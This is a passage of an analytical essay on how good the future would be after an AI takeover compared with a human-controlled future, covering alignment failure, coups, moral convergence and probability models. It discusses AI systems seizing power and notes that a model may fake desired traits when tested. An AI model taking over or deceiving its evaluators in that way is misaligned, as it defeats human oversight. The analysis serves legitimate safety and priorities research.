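However, neither the average AI system nor the average human will take over. If an AI system seizes power, its training has failed in some way, so its values are probably worse than average. They could be much worse, because people know less about what future AI systems will want than about what humans want. Davidson thinks this makes AI takeover look only moderately worse. Whether a system seizes power depends mainly on whether it respects the law and accepts human correction, and developers might fail to instil those traits but still give it decent goals.

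Humans who seize power are also worse than average. Davidson expects them to be self-obsessed and ruthless, and thinks humans are more likely than AI systems to be cruel out of sadism or revenge. However, a dictator with total security and unlimited wealth has less to gain from mistreating people, and might behave better than they did while gaining power.

Davidson also doubts that an AI system's goals would be alien. On this view, the world divides naturally into concepts that both humans and AI systems learn, so a system would probably care about things that humans recognise. A commenter replies that systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, routinely pick up goals their trainers never intended. In an example from image recognition, a system learned to identify rulers instead of tumours. Another commenter points out that this is evidence about whether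 AI systems learn the intended goal, not about whether the goal they do learn makes sense to humans, as "identify rulers" does. But a goal can be easy to understand and still be worthless, as the paperclip example shows, so this second reply does little to raise T.

The last argument, which Davidson considers very important, is about competence. An AI system able to take over the world would have to be extremely capable, so it would be less likely than a human to ruin the future by mishandling a threat or a negotiation. This advantage disappears if the human follows good AI advice, which a dictator with superhuman AI advisers could easily do.

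Evan Hubinger, commenting as evhub, raises the objection that matters most for T. Hubinger thinks Davidson is right if alignment turns out to be easy but wrong if it's hard, because harder alignment makes takeover more likely and also makes the values of the AI system that takes over worse.

This lowers T by more than it might seem. Suppose alignment is equally likely to be easy or hard. If it is easy, the chance of takeover is 2% and a takeover is worth 0.15. If it is hard, the chance is 40% and a takeover is worth 0.01. Since 20 out of every 21 takeovers happen in the hard case, T, the value given that a takeover happens, is only about 0.017, compared with 0.08 for the simple average of the two values. Someone who estimates T by imagining today's polite chatbots in charge is considering the easy case, in which takeover is less likely. Another commenter adds that AI systems that humans almost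 aligned are more likely to keep some human values, so takeovers that safety work could narrowly have prevented may be better than most.

A commenter argues that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human takeover to end in human extinction, since almost nobody wants extinction and most human desires involve other people. The reply is that no human has ever held that much power, and that a dictator who could replace everyone with AI companions, funnier and friendlier than any human, might do so. The first commenter answers that even under a terrible dictator the survivors have some chance of a better future, which extinction removes forever. This is a good reason to prefer a human takeover if the regime might fall, but a much weaker one if advanced technology has made the regime permanent.

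Even if Davidson is right, preventing AI takeover is still worthwhile unless human takeover is very likely to follow. For example, if an AI takeover is worth 0.05, a human takeover 0.03, and a future with neither 0.30, more than about 93% of the futures that escape AI takeover would have to end in human takeover for K to fall below T.

### How aliens could make takeover worse than extinction

A takeover by AI systems that feel nothing and want nothing of value could be worth less than zero, according to MacAskill and Trammell. They define value as the difference that life from Earth makes to the universe, and they think there is about an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did. An AI system that spread through space making paperclips would take resources that those aliens might have used well.

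They model this with a few simplifying assumptions. Let f be the expected value of a human future before considering aliens, and f* the value of the best feasible one. Let A be the share of humanity's potential resources that aliens would use, in expectation, if life from Earth didn't. When two civilisations meet, they split equally the resources both would have used, so spreading from Earth leaves the aliens with A/2 less of humanity's potential resources. Value is proportional to resources, and aliens on average use theirs as well as humans do. The aliens therefore produce f × A/2 less value, which has to be subtracted from the value of every future in which anything spreads from Earth.

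With f* at 1, f at 0.2 and A at 0.5, this loss is 0.05:

| Future | Ignoring aliens | Measured from extinction | Measured from a worthless takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible human future | 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Expected human future | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| Extinction of all life from Earth | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Takeover by AI that spreads but creates nothing of value | 0 | −0.05 | 0 |

Preventing extinction gains only 0.15, because aliens would make some good use of the space left empty. Preventing a takeover gains 0.20, a third more. But if aliens would mostly use their resources to cause suffering, even a takeover worth nothing would be better than extinction.

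A T of −0.05 is well outside the near-zero band, so this takeover would count as survival under MacAskill and Trammell's definition. Preventing it would then count as work on "Flourishing", the value of surviving futures, which they argue deserves more attention. To avoid strengthening their argument merely by relabelling takeover prevention, they move the zero point to the value of a takeover by AI systems that spread, feel nothing and pursue a worthless goal. This raises K and T equally, so K − T stays at 0.20 and the value of preventing takeover doesn't change.

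On the assumptions above, aliens don't lower Flourishing on the new scale, because they reduce the value of all three futures where something spreads from Earth by the same 0.05, and that loss cancels out. MacAskill and Trammell write that aliens do still lower it.

T could also be negative without any aliens. An AI system might value frustrating what others want, or carry out threats to cause suffering. Greenblatt also considers whether a system might develop a distorted goal about humans because humans feature heavily in its training. He thinks this is unlikely, and probably much less bad than a future optimised for suffering.

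### Making a takeover less bad

If T can vary, raising it is worth something even when the risk stays the same. The gain is the chance of takeover multiplied by the improvement:

Gain = (1 − P) × (Tx − Tb)

With a 10% chance of takeover, raising T by one percentage point is worth 0.001, half as much as cutting the risk by one point when K is 0.20 and T is 0. With a 25% chance of takeover, raising T by one point is worth 0.0025, which is more than the one-point cut in risk. The better a takeover would be, the less there is to gain from preventing one, so raising T and preventing takeover partly substitute for each other. Work on P and work on K, by contrast, make each other more valuable.

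Removing the worst outcomes may be the most realistic way to raise T. If 2% of takeovers would be as bad as the best future is good, eliminating them would raise T by 0.02. At a 10% risk of takeover, this is worth 0.002, roughly the same as a one-percentage-point cut in the risk. Finnveden suggests ensuring that AI systems have no spiteful preferences, which might arise if developers trained them only on zero-sum games. AI systems that bargained well with other powers, including aliens, would also do less damage. *Plan B*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, recommends similar work against spite and sadism. It also describes Bostrom's idea that an AI system could have fallback values, such as the average of what distant civilisations want.

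Giving a misaligned system all human values looks much harder. Finnveden doubts that developers could do it without also being able to make the system safe. Simpler traits, such as a lack of spite or some desire for humans to get what they want, might be easier to instil than a willingness to accept correction. Finnveden proposes studying how training data and methods shape these traits, then choosing methods that reliably produce good ones. As a last resort, a company could train several models under different conditions and deploy the one that tested best. But nobody can safely test how a model behaves once humans have lost control, and a model that can detect which traits its testers are looking for may fake them.

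Very few people work on any of this. MacAskill and Trammell call even the latent interest in getting misaligned AI to produce a somewhat better future "tiny". When developers choose which goals to try to give AI systems, MacAskill and Trammell want them to also consider what happens if alignment fails, so that a superintelligent system that disempowered humanity anyway would still produce a good future.

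Such goals could also make a takeover more likely. Davidson notes that today's models already have goals, such as human welfare, that could give them a reason to seek power. With a 10% risk, a K of 0.20 and a T of 0, a change that raised T to 0.05 would be worth making only if it added less than about 3.3 percentage points to the risk. Davidson's proposal might avoid this trade-off. Developers could train a coding system in a virtual company instead of alone on automatically graded tasks. The system would deal with colleagues and customers, and evaluators would sometimes check whether it behaved honestly and kindly. Davidson thinks this system would be less likely to take over and would create a better future if it did.

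## How good a future without AI takeover would be

If humans avoid an AI takeover, they could build a wonderful civilisation, waste most of what they have, or cause suffering on an enormous scale. K, the expected value of a future without takeover, averages over these outcomes. There are arguments that K is close to 1, that it is below 0.1, and that it is negative.

### Maxipok and Dichotomy

Bostrom's maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of an OK outcome, leaves K out because any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe counts as OK. Bostrom had earlier written that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who care about total welfare and are neutral about risk.

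Ignoring the quality of the future is safe if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. Bostrom suggested this condition, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* calls Dichotomy. Stated precisely, the condition is that nearly all likely futures are worth either very little or a great deal, and no one can produce a future outside those two groups.

Suppose every future is worth either between 0 and 0.01 or between 0.95 and 1. Moving a future from the low group to the high group adds at least 0.94, while improving one already in the high group adds at most 0.05. If 80% of futures without takeover are in the high group, K is about 0.78. The only good way to raise K is to increase that 80% by preventing other existential catastrophes.

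Dichotomy seems false at first, because an immortal dictator with permanent control of the world could make the future as good as possible, as bad as possible or anything in between, depending on what they wanted. MacAskill and Assadi still think three arguments for Dichotomy deserve a proper answer.

### Convergence on what is best

Bostrom suggests that many civilisations, once they are good enough, would gradually approach the best possible course, much as an object near a planet either escapes its gravity or falls all the way in. MacAskill and Assadi take him to mean that any civilisation able to achieve 1% of possible value would end up achieving something like 90%.

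Superintelligent AI makes this more plausible. Many moral disagreements rest on factual mistakes or bad reasoning, which AI advisers could correct. Bostrom has compared the most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, mentions that a surprising number of people who read drafts thought even a global dictator would have a good chance of working out what is truly valuable and bringing it about.

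But the dictator might work out what is good and not care. Even if believing that something is good makes people want to do it, a dictator who liked the current plan could refuse to hear moral arguments. Ordinary people might not listen either. Someone may suspect that after countless years of reflection they would stop putting their partner's interests above a stranger's, and still buy their partner a birthday present. Politicians choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them how to act on it rather than whether it is mistaken.

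Moral agreement today is weak evidence that people will agree in the future. Nearly everyone values health and money because they are useful for almost any goal. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot will still be close together after ten metres, whichever way they walk, but they may be very far apart after 100 miles. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they want would both build hospitals today. If they could redesign minds, the first might fill the world with featureless bliss, and the second might see almost no value in that world.

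Past moral progress offers only weak reassurance that the future will go well. People naturally approve of the changes that produced their own values. Much of the progress also happened because mistreated groups protested. Chickens can't protest, and humans kill roughly 200 million of them every day. Developers could also design digital minds that never complain.

Convergence also faces a problem whether or not there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, they may be so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there aren't, nothing makes different people reach the same views when they reflect. Two people could both become classical utilitarians and still disagree about which experiences are best, and therefore about what to do with billions of galaxies.

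### What very rich people would want

Wealth might bring about convergence even if argument doesn't. Most people want things for themselves and also care at least a little about doing good. Economists call such preferences quasilinear if utility, a measure of how well someone's wants are satisfied, has this form:

U = f(x) + g(y)

Here x is spending on oneself and y is spending on moral aims. Each extra dollar adds less to f than the one before, but every dollar adds about the same amount to g.

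Suppose someone values spending x dollars on themselves at the natural logarithm of x, and spending y dollars on moral aims at y divided by a million. An extra dollar spent on themselves adds about 1/x, which is more than the millionth it would add if spent on moral aims until x reaches $1 million. They therefore spend the first $1 million on themselves and everything else on moral aims. If they have $1 billion, 99.9% of it goes to moral aims. Someone who cared a thousand times less about doing good would keep the first $1 billion, but would still give away 99.9% of $1 trillion. After AI automates the economy, the people making decisions could be millions or even billions of times richer than decision-makers are today, so even if they care only slightly about doing good, they might devote nearly all resources to it.

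The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that the resources will go to whichever desire is slowest to be satisfied as resources grow, and that desire could be selfish. Some people might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000 years, or want to collect as many galaxies as they can. Competition can also make selfish desires hard to satisfy. One person who wants to be the richest in the world can stop once they are, but if a thousand people want it, no amount of wealth will satisfy them all.

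Moral aims can also be mistaken. MacAskill and Assadi, for example, imagine people spending their share of the universe on endless temples to a favourite god. And rich people today don't behave as the formula predicts. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of those earnings.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider another way altruism could become more influential. Altruists may save more than selfish people because they care about future people, and so come to own a growing share of the world. But people with other long-term goals, such as collectors and temple builders, would save too, and the process could be too slow if people settle the biggest questions soon after advanced AI arrives.

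### An upper limit on value

Dichotomy could also hold because a near-best future is easy to reach. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people, all wonderfully happy and free to live almost as they like. War has ended, science advances safely, Earth is a natural paradise and animals suffer very little. Few people would give up a guarantee of this future for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a better future, no matter how much better it was.

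That preference makes sense if value has an upper limit. Value could rise with the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, but more and more slowly, so that it never passes some maximum. If common-sense utopia is near that maximum, a great many other futures are too, and K could be high. A limit also helps with a puzzle called fanaticism, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff outweighs any certain good.

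A common-sense utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future if value has no upper limit. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, points out that about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. If value is proportional to resources, even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the value that is feasible.

The limit has to be in a narrow range to support Dichotomy. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to get near it, but high enough that the world isn't near it already, or there would be little to gain from the long-run future.

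A larger problem is that the universe probably contains far more than humans and their descendants. Suppose total welfare of N units has a value of N/(N + 1), which never reaches 1. If nobody else exists, humans who create 2 units instead of 1 raise the value from 0.5 to 0.67, a gain of only a third. But if aliens have already created a million units, creating 2 more adds almost twice as much value as creating 1. The limit then no longer makes an ordinary good future nearly as good as the best one, and it makes today's choices depend on how well distant aliens and ancient Egyptians lived, which seems absurd.

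Someone could avoid this by applying the limit only to the difference that humanity makes. The result would then depend on how the theory treats bad things.

- Suppose it measures good and bad separately, each with its own limit, and common-sense utopia around one star gets halfway to the limit for good. By symmetry, one star's worth of misery gets halfway to the limit for bad. A civilisation spread across all 10²² reachable stars would lose half its value if people on just one of them were that miserable.
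- Suppose it subtracts the bad from the good before applying the limit. A million galaxies of misery, a compensating amount of happiness and one extra common-sense utopia would then count as a mostly-great future, but without that one utopia it would be no better than extinction.

A mostly-great future (one worth at least half as much as the best feasible one) is easy to reach only under the subtracting version. That version is a strange view, and it also has problems with negative futures.

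### How much better the best uses of resources are

The last argument for Dichotomy uses a hypothetical good called valorium, which produces more moral value per unit of resources than anything else. If pleasure is all that matters, valorium might be whatever computer hardware generates the most pleasure per joule. If every other use of those resources is thousands of times less valuable, then a future full of valorium is excellent and nearly all others are close to worthless by comparison.

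MacAskill and Assadi call this view "extremity of the best". Their precise version is, roughly, that near-best uses of resources are on average more than a thousand times as valuable as other positive uses. They warn against arguing for it on the grounds that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost every possible arrangement is also not a car, but car companies still make cars. Near-best uses have to be compared with things people are likely to do.

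Reports of extreme experiences give the view some support. Bertrand Russell wrote that the ecstasy he found in love was worth most of a lifetime, and Fyodor Dostoevsky described similar bliss during his epileptic seizures. In one survey, over half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

Perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and there is some indication that pleasure does too. Some kinds of experience could still be vastly better than others. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but either may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

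MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between a guaranteed ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a gamble. The gamble is a 99.9% chance of ten years that feel neutral and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience. Someone who prefers the guarantee seems to think that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than the best they have had. But they may be unable to imagine it. Evolution selected more strongly for terrible pain than for rapturous joy, because an animal can lose all its future offspring in minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Other kinds of mind might have joys as extreme as the worst human pain.

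MacAskill and Assadi end up agnostic, which seems right when the claimed difference in value is a factor of a thousand. *No Easy Eutopia* makes the weaker, more believable claim that only a small fraction of likely uses are even half as good as the best.

This argument for Dichotomy also implies that K could be low. If only valorium has value, most surviving futures are near the bottom of the scale unless people deliberately make valorium. Convergence or a low limit on value would instead put most of them near the top.

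### Divided resources and uncertain theories

People with different values may divide the future between them. Suppose groups that make valorium control 30% of the reachable galaxies, and everyone else's projects are a thousandth as valuable. The future is then worth about 0.30, which puts it in neither of Dichotomy's two groups. Raising the valorium makers' share to 31% adds about 0.01 without preventing any existential catastrophe. Individuals can also split their resources between selfish projects, good causes and mistaken ones.

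This objection holds even if extremity of the best is true, or if most societies converge but some don't. It is weaker if value has a low upper limit, because 30% of the galaxies might be plenty to reach it. Even then, the others might use their 70% to cause suffering, so the total could be anywhere from good to terrible.

Uncertainty also seems to count against Dichotomy. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to a theory on which every future is worth either 0 or 1, and a 50% chance to a theory on which the values of futures are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Averaging the two puts half the probability between 0 and 1, so the combined distribution isn't dichotomous.

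That argument is too hasty, as MacAskill and Assadi admit, because it assumes that the best future is equally good on both theories. If it is 1,000 times better on the dichotomous theory, the common scale runs from 0 to 1,000. Every future on the other theory is then worth between 0 and 1, close to the bottom of that scale, so Dichotomy still holds after averaging.

The question is whether more is at stake if Dichotomy is true. Perhaps moral truths that attract every civilisation would matter more than mere preferences, but people could know such truths and ignore them, as the dictator might. An upper limit on value gives no reason to think the best future is better than it would be without the limit. Extremity of the best raises the stakes on some methods of comparing theories. But if a theory with a ratio of 1,000 gets extra weight for that reason, theories with ratios of 100,000 and 10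 billion should get progressively more. Unless our confidence in these theories falls as fast as their ratios rise, the expected value of the best use of resources grows without limit, and the method gives no usable answer.

Divided resources seem the better of the two objections, because they don't depend on any method of comparing moral theories.

### Why K may be low

Without Dichotomy, survival doesn't guarantee a good future. MacAskill and Moorhouse think one serious moral error could lose most of the future's value, even in a rich and peaceful world where everyone is content. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that practised some mixture of slavery, the subjugation of women and cruel punishment. Many of those people, including some of the victims, didn't see that these practices were wrong. People with very different values think we are making similar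 errors now. A vegan might point to factory farms, an opponent of abortion to over 70 million abortions a year, and a socialist to extreme inequality.

Advanced technology creates new opportunities for such mistakes, and everyone living with the results might feel that nothing is wrong. Digital minds could become the great majority of all beings, and if people treat them as software, their lives could be much worse than they might have been. If people instead give them full voting rights, the fast-growing digital population would soon outvote everyone else, which would be a disaster if human values matter in particular. A society might also be wrong about what makes a life good, and fill the universe with blissful minds when knowledge and friendship are what matter, or the reverse. Whoever reaches distant star systems first might keep them forever.

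MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this with a toy model in which a future's value is the product of independent factors, as it is with Yudkowsky's ingredients of value. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, three quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48. If 0.48 is the best feasible value, the average future achieves only about 6.5% of it, even though each factor averages 0.5.

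*Thoughts on William MacAskill’s Better Futures* objects that the factors can't be negative, even though people could easily produce futures that are worse than nothing. It also suggests that with hundreds of factors the average future might be worth around 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. The first objection is serious, but the second overlooks that if the best feasible future is the one at the 99.99th percentile, adding factors lowers its value too. With 67 factors, the average value is about 10⁻²⁰, but the 99.99th percentile is only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, so the average future is worth about 0.3% of the best feasible one.

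A low K doesn't have to mean a bleak future. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* suggests that even the present world with all its pain removed might score no higher than 0.00001 on this scale. But the scale also implies that if a wonderful-seeming future is worth 0.5, a gamble with a 60% chance of the best future and a 40% chance of extinction is better than a guarantee of the wonderful-seeming one. Anyone who would refuse that gamble should give the wonderful-seeming future a score of at least 0.6.

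### Trade between moral views

People who disagree about values can sometimes all get most of what they want. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a small minority wants to create as much welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and both would think the result nearly perfect. Two groups could also share the same resources. If one cares only about bliss and the other mostly about wisdom, they could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise.

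Moral trade of this kind is rare today, partly because people can't trust each other to keep their side of a bargain. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligent AI to make unbreakable contracts possible and to find bargains that humans would miss. They think trade is the most likely way to reach a mostly-great future if the target is narrow.

Trade works badly between groups that all want as many resources as possible for one specific purpose. If one group wants every galaxy full of bliss and another wants every galaxy full of temples, neither can offer anything the other would accept in exchange for a galaxy. Groups that seem similar can have the least to trade. For example, two religions that both prize worship but have different gods may gain less from a deal with each other than either would from a deal with environmentalists.

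Threats could make bargaining do more harm than good. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to torture billions of them unless people who do care hand over resources. Even if nobody carries out a threat, those with the best values may lose most of what they have, because they are less willing to make threats.

If groups carry out enough threats to use up a small but meaningful share of all resources, the prospects depend on which moral view is correct:

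| The correct moral view | Mostly-great future if groups carry out threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has a low upper limit, bad is subtracted from good first, and bad doesn't count much more than good | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad counts much more than good | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has a low upper limit, and good and bad count separately | Unlikely, and the total may be below zero | Likely |
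| Value is proportional to resources | Unlikely, unless its aims fit well with other people's | Unlikely, with the same exception |

Trade also requires someone with power to hold the correct view, or something close to it. If a dozen people control everything, perhaps none of them will hold it. A majority could also ban whatever a minority most values, as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

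In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the value of a surviving future at under 1% of what it might be. He raised this to nearly 10% in light of arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it to between 5% and 10% after closer analysis. These are estimates of Flourishing, so the matching K would be somewhat lower.

Using a rough calculation based on guesses, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it makes sense to act as if convergence were possible even if it probably isn't. Someone who expects no convergence might conclude that the best plan is to seek power. Suppose that without convergence, a person who works for decades to increase their power a hundredfold gets the future to a millionth of what it would be worth, by their own values, if they had all the power. If people do tend to converge, and survival has an 80% chance and leads to a future worth 0.10, then raising the chance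 of survival by one part in a hundred thousand does about as much good, and a career spent on that could plausibly do more.

### Why K may be negative

People with suffering-focused views give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. If a unit of suffering counts 100 times as much as a unit of happiness, a future with 98 units of happiness and 2 of suffering is worth 98 − 200, or −102. On stricter views, no amount of happiness can make up for the worst suffering, and almost any large civilisation will contain some suffering of that kind.

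K can also be negative for people who never meant to give suffering priority. Many people find it natural that the value of good futures has an upper limit, but find it hard to believe that the badness of terrible futures has one. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a solar system full of beings in lifelong agony, and ten times as many of these beings seems about ten times as bad.

Suppose common-sense utopia in one solar system is already close to the upper limit on value, and call its value 1. There are about 10²² star systems within reach, so a future that used all of them for agony would be worth −10²² or less. Anyone who puts the chance of that future above one in 10²² must then conclude that human survival is bad in expectation, even if they chose an upper limit in order to defend Maxipok.

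Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, argue that a future in which humans or their descendants settle space is probably good on most views on which welfare matters. If that future simply extends the present into space, whether their model gives a positive total depends on how animals are weighted. The total is positive if each animal counts in proportion to its number of neurons, because happy humans dominate, but negative if each counts in proportion to the square root of that number, because suffering wild animals dominate.

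Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more weight on what future people will want. Future people could want what people today would value after careful reflection, the exact opposite, or things that don't matter either way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the opposite is by far the least likely, because there are countless things to want and very few people want others to suffer. If future people have great power to get what they want, they will probably use more of it to create good lives than bad ones.

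Indifference can still do great harm. People built factory farms because they like cheap meat, not because they want animals to suffer, and a future society might treat digital workers the same way. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that a little deliberate kindness could outweigh the harm from a lot of indifference, because minds designed for happiness would experience far more happiness per unit of resources than minds designed for work would experience suffering.

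This reply is weaker if good lives are harder to create than bad ones. Many people think a really good life needs freedom, friendship, knowledge and variety as well as pleasure, but severe pain alone is enough to make a life terrible. A future where half of these things went right could then contain little of value and a great deal of suffering. The reply also won't persuade people who think that happiness elsewhere can't compensate for torture.

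Preventing takeover can be good even if K is negative, because the gain depends on K − T. If K is −0.10 and T is −0.15, cutting takeover risk by one percentage point is still worth 0.0005, although preventing extinction would do harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect misaligned AI to settle space too, with less concern for any minds it created, so they think even pessimists about humanity have reason to support alignment work. Their argument requires T to be lower than K. It might not be, because AI systems with no interest in sentient beings might create few of them, while humans might create trillions and treat some cruelly.

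### Keeping options open

Someone who can't tell whether K is positive might still want humanity to survive, because extinction can't be undone, while later generations will know more and can choose not to continue if the future looks bad. Suppose the future has a 50% chance of being worth 1 and a 50% chance of being worth −1, so that K is 0. If people could recognise every bad future early and end it painlessly, K would rise to 0.5.

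*The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed* objects that people in the worst futures will be the least able or willing to end them. A civilisation with the compassion and coordination to end itself probably wouldn't have become terrible. If people could stop only one bad future in ten, K in the example would rise from 0 to just 0.05.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that being able to stop space settlement adds little value. To stop it, future people would need good values, a better understanding of what settling space would involve, and enough coordination to prevent any single group from going ahead, and people like that would probably settle space fairly well anyway. In a model where the value of the future has a 90% chance of being between −0.9 and 0.9, they put the benefit of being able to stop at 0.07. Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value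 of the Long-Term Future*, also judges the benefit "neither clearly positive, nor big".

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher quoted in the same critique of option value, adds that extinction isn't the only way to lose the option. Groups that set off for distant stars before they have reflected together may be too far apart to coordinate afterwards, and AI systems that disempower humans could cause suffering on a vast scale. DiGiovanni thinks this weakens the case for prioritizing extinction prevention. It gives some support to preventing takeover, but DiGiovanni notes that preventing the worst suffering may be easier than ensuring that AI systems never want to disempower anyone.

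One commenter doubts that even careful reflection would help much, because many people have values the commenter finds horrifying, such as a wish for harsh retribution. People could reflect without questioning those values, just as a paperclip-making AI could consider whether to make its paperclips green or blue without questioning whether to make them at all.

Lukas Gloor, who also writes about suffering-focused priorities, thinks people have greatly exaggerated the argument but doesn't dismiss it. If thoughtful altruists controlled the future, they would still have some suffering to prevent, and they might discover something that changes which risks look worst. Gloor thinks this makes reducing extinction risk considerably, but not overwhelmingly, more important for people unsure whether to prioritize suffering.

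## Other problems that must be solved for the work to pay off

If engineers prevent an AI takeover but a general later uses obedient AI systems to seize permanent power, the engineers may have achieved very little. Preventing takeover produces most of its value only if people also prevent coups, so coup prevention is a prerequisite problem for takeover prevention.

Suppose that solving problem A adds g to the value of the future if people also solve problem B, and h if they don't. B is a prerequisite for A if h is less than half of g, and a strict prerequisite if h is zero. For example, if avoiding takeover adds 0.30 in a world without a coup and 0.02 in a world with one, preventing coups is a prerequisite.

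Work on the long-run future usually pays off only if people also solve several other problems, so Forethought's note on timelines recommends asking how likely they are to do so, as well as how much progress is possible on the problem at hand. Plenty of other good work has no such prerequisites. A malaria net, for example, protects a child whether or not anyone repairs the village school.

### How the probabilities multiply

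Suppose the future is worth 1 if people solve n problems and 0 if they fail at any of them. Let p1 be the chance that they solve the first, p2 the chance that they solve the second given that they solve the first, and so on. The expected value of the future is then:

V = p1 × p2 × … × pn

The probabilities after p1 have to be conditional, because a society competent enough to solve one problem is probably better than average at solving others. Suppose there is a 50% chance of preventing takeover, a 50% chance of preventing coups and a 40% chance of preventing both. The factor for coups should then be 80%, the chance of preventing them in a world that prevents takeover. Using 50% would put the chance of preventing both at 25%, which is too low.

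Raising one probability, pj, by one percentage point without changing the others adds 0.01 × V/pj. Dividing V by pj leaves the product of all the other probabilities, which is the chance that everything else goes right. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, V is 0.09, and the possible gains are:

| Starting probability | Raise it by one point | Raise it by a tenth of itself | Raise it to 1 |
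|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0010 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.0018 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.0045 | 0.009 | 0.36 |

Raising the probability of solving a problem by a given proportion is worth the same for every problem, as it is for P and K. A percentage point is worth most on the problem that people are least likely to solve. That problem isn't necessarily the best place to work, since its probability may be low because it is hard, and a point there could take ten times as much work as a point elsewhere. But a problem that people will probably solve anyway offers little room for improvement. For example, solving the first problem completely gains only 0.01.

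### Four problems that remain after avoiding takeover

Taylor and MacAskill use this method to estimate K in the appendix to Forethought's note. They assume that nearly all the expected value of the future comes from near-best futures, and that a world without takeover is very unlikely to reach one unless it solves each of four problems in the next century.

- Extreme concentration of power in the hands of fewer than 20 people.
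- Other catastrophes, mainly engineered pandemics and great-power war.
- A lack of good-enough values, which means that too few people with power start from values that would lead them to a near-best future if they reflected well.
- A failure of reflection or aggregation. People might settle on their values too early or fall for corrupting ideas, or groups with different values might make threats instead of deals.

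The years in the table below are when AI fully automates AI research. Each probability assumes that the world has avoided takeover and the failures in the rows above it.

| Chance of success | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
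| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding reflection or aggregation failure | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| K, as printed | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| K, recalculated | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Both authors think extreme concentration of power is least likely if automation comes in 2035. If it comes in 2027, AI will probably advance very fast, which makes a coup in the United States easier. Taylor puts the risk of such a coup at about 22% in 2027 if the United States dominates, but only 7% in 2045. By then, however, China is much more likely to have a decisive advantage over every other country, which both authors think would lead to extreme concentration about half the time.

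For 2035, MacAskill guesses that there is a 75% chance that some country gains a decisive advantage. If one does, he puts an 80% chance on the United States, with a 10% risk of concentration, and a 20% chance on China, with a 50% risk. The weighted average risk is 18%. Multiplying by 75% gives 13.5%, which leaves the 86.5% in the table. The same calculation with Taylor's guesses for 2045 gives 73%, close to the 75% in the table.

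Neither author gives other catastrophes much weight. Taylor expects defences against bioweapons to be better at later dates, but also expects more people to be able to make the weapons and more years in which a war could start. Very fast progress might prevent a war, because one side could win the race before the other noticed it had a reason to fight.

Both authors think good-enough values are most likely in 2035 too. Taylor worries that people in a hurry will lock in values that are not quite right. Power could also rest with only 100 people, which doesn't count as extreme concentration but makes it less likely that anyone in control has good values. Taylor thinks so few people are more likely to hold power in 2027 and 2045 than in 2035.

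Both authors think an open society aids reflection by helping the best ideas to win, but MacAskill also considers Taylor's suggestion that AI-made propaganda could become so powerful that only state control over information would protect people from it. Taylor adds that a society that got past the earlier problems in 2027 would have done so under harder conditions, which is stronger evidence of its competence. MacAskill is particularly unsure about this row.

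### Checking the sums

Taylor's four figures for 2045 multiply to about 0.157, not 0.14. The printed total would be right if the chance of good-enough values were 50% instead of 55%, so perhaps Taylor changed that guess and forgot to update the total. MacAskill's total for 2045 is also slightly off, by about 0.001. The ratios between dates change as follows:

| Ratio of K | Taylor, printed | Taylor, recalculated | MacAskill, printed | MacAskill, recalculated |
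|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 to 2027 | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 2035 to 2045 | 1.93 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.62 |

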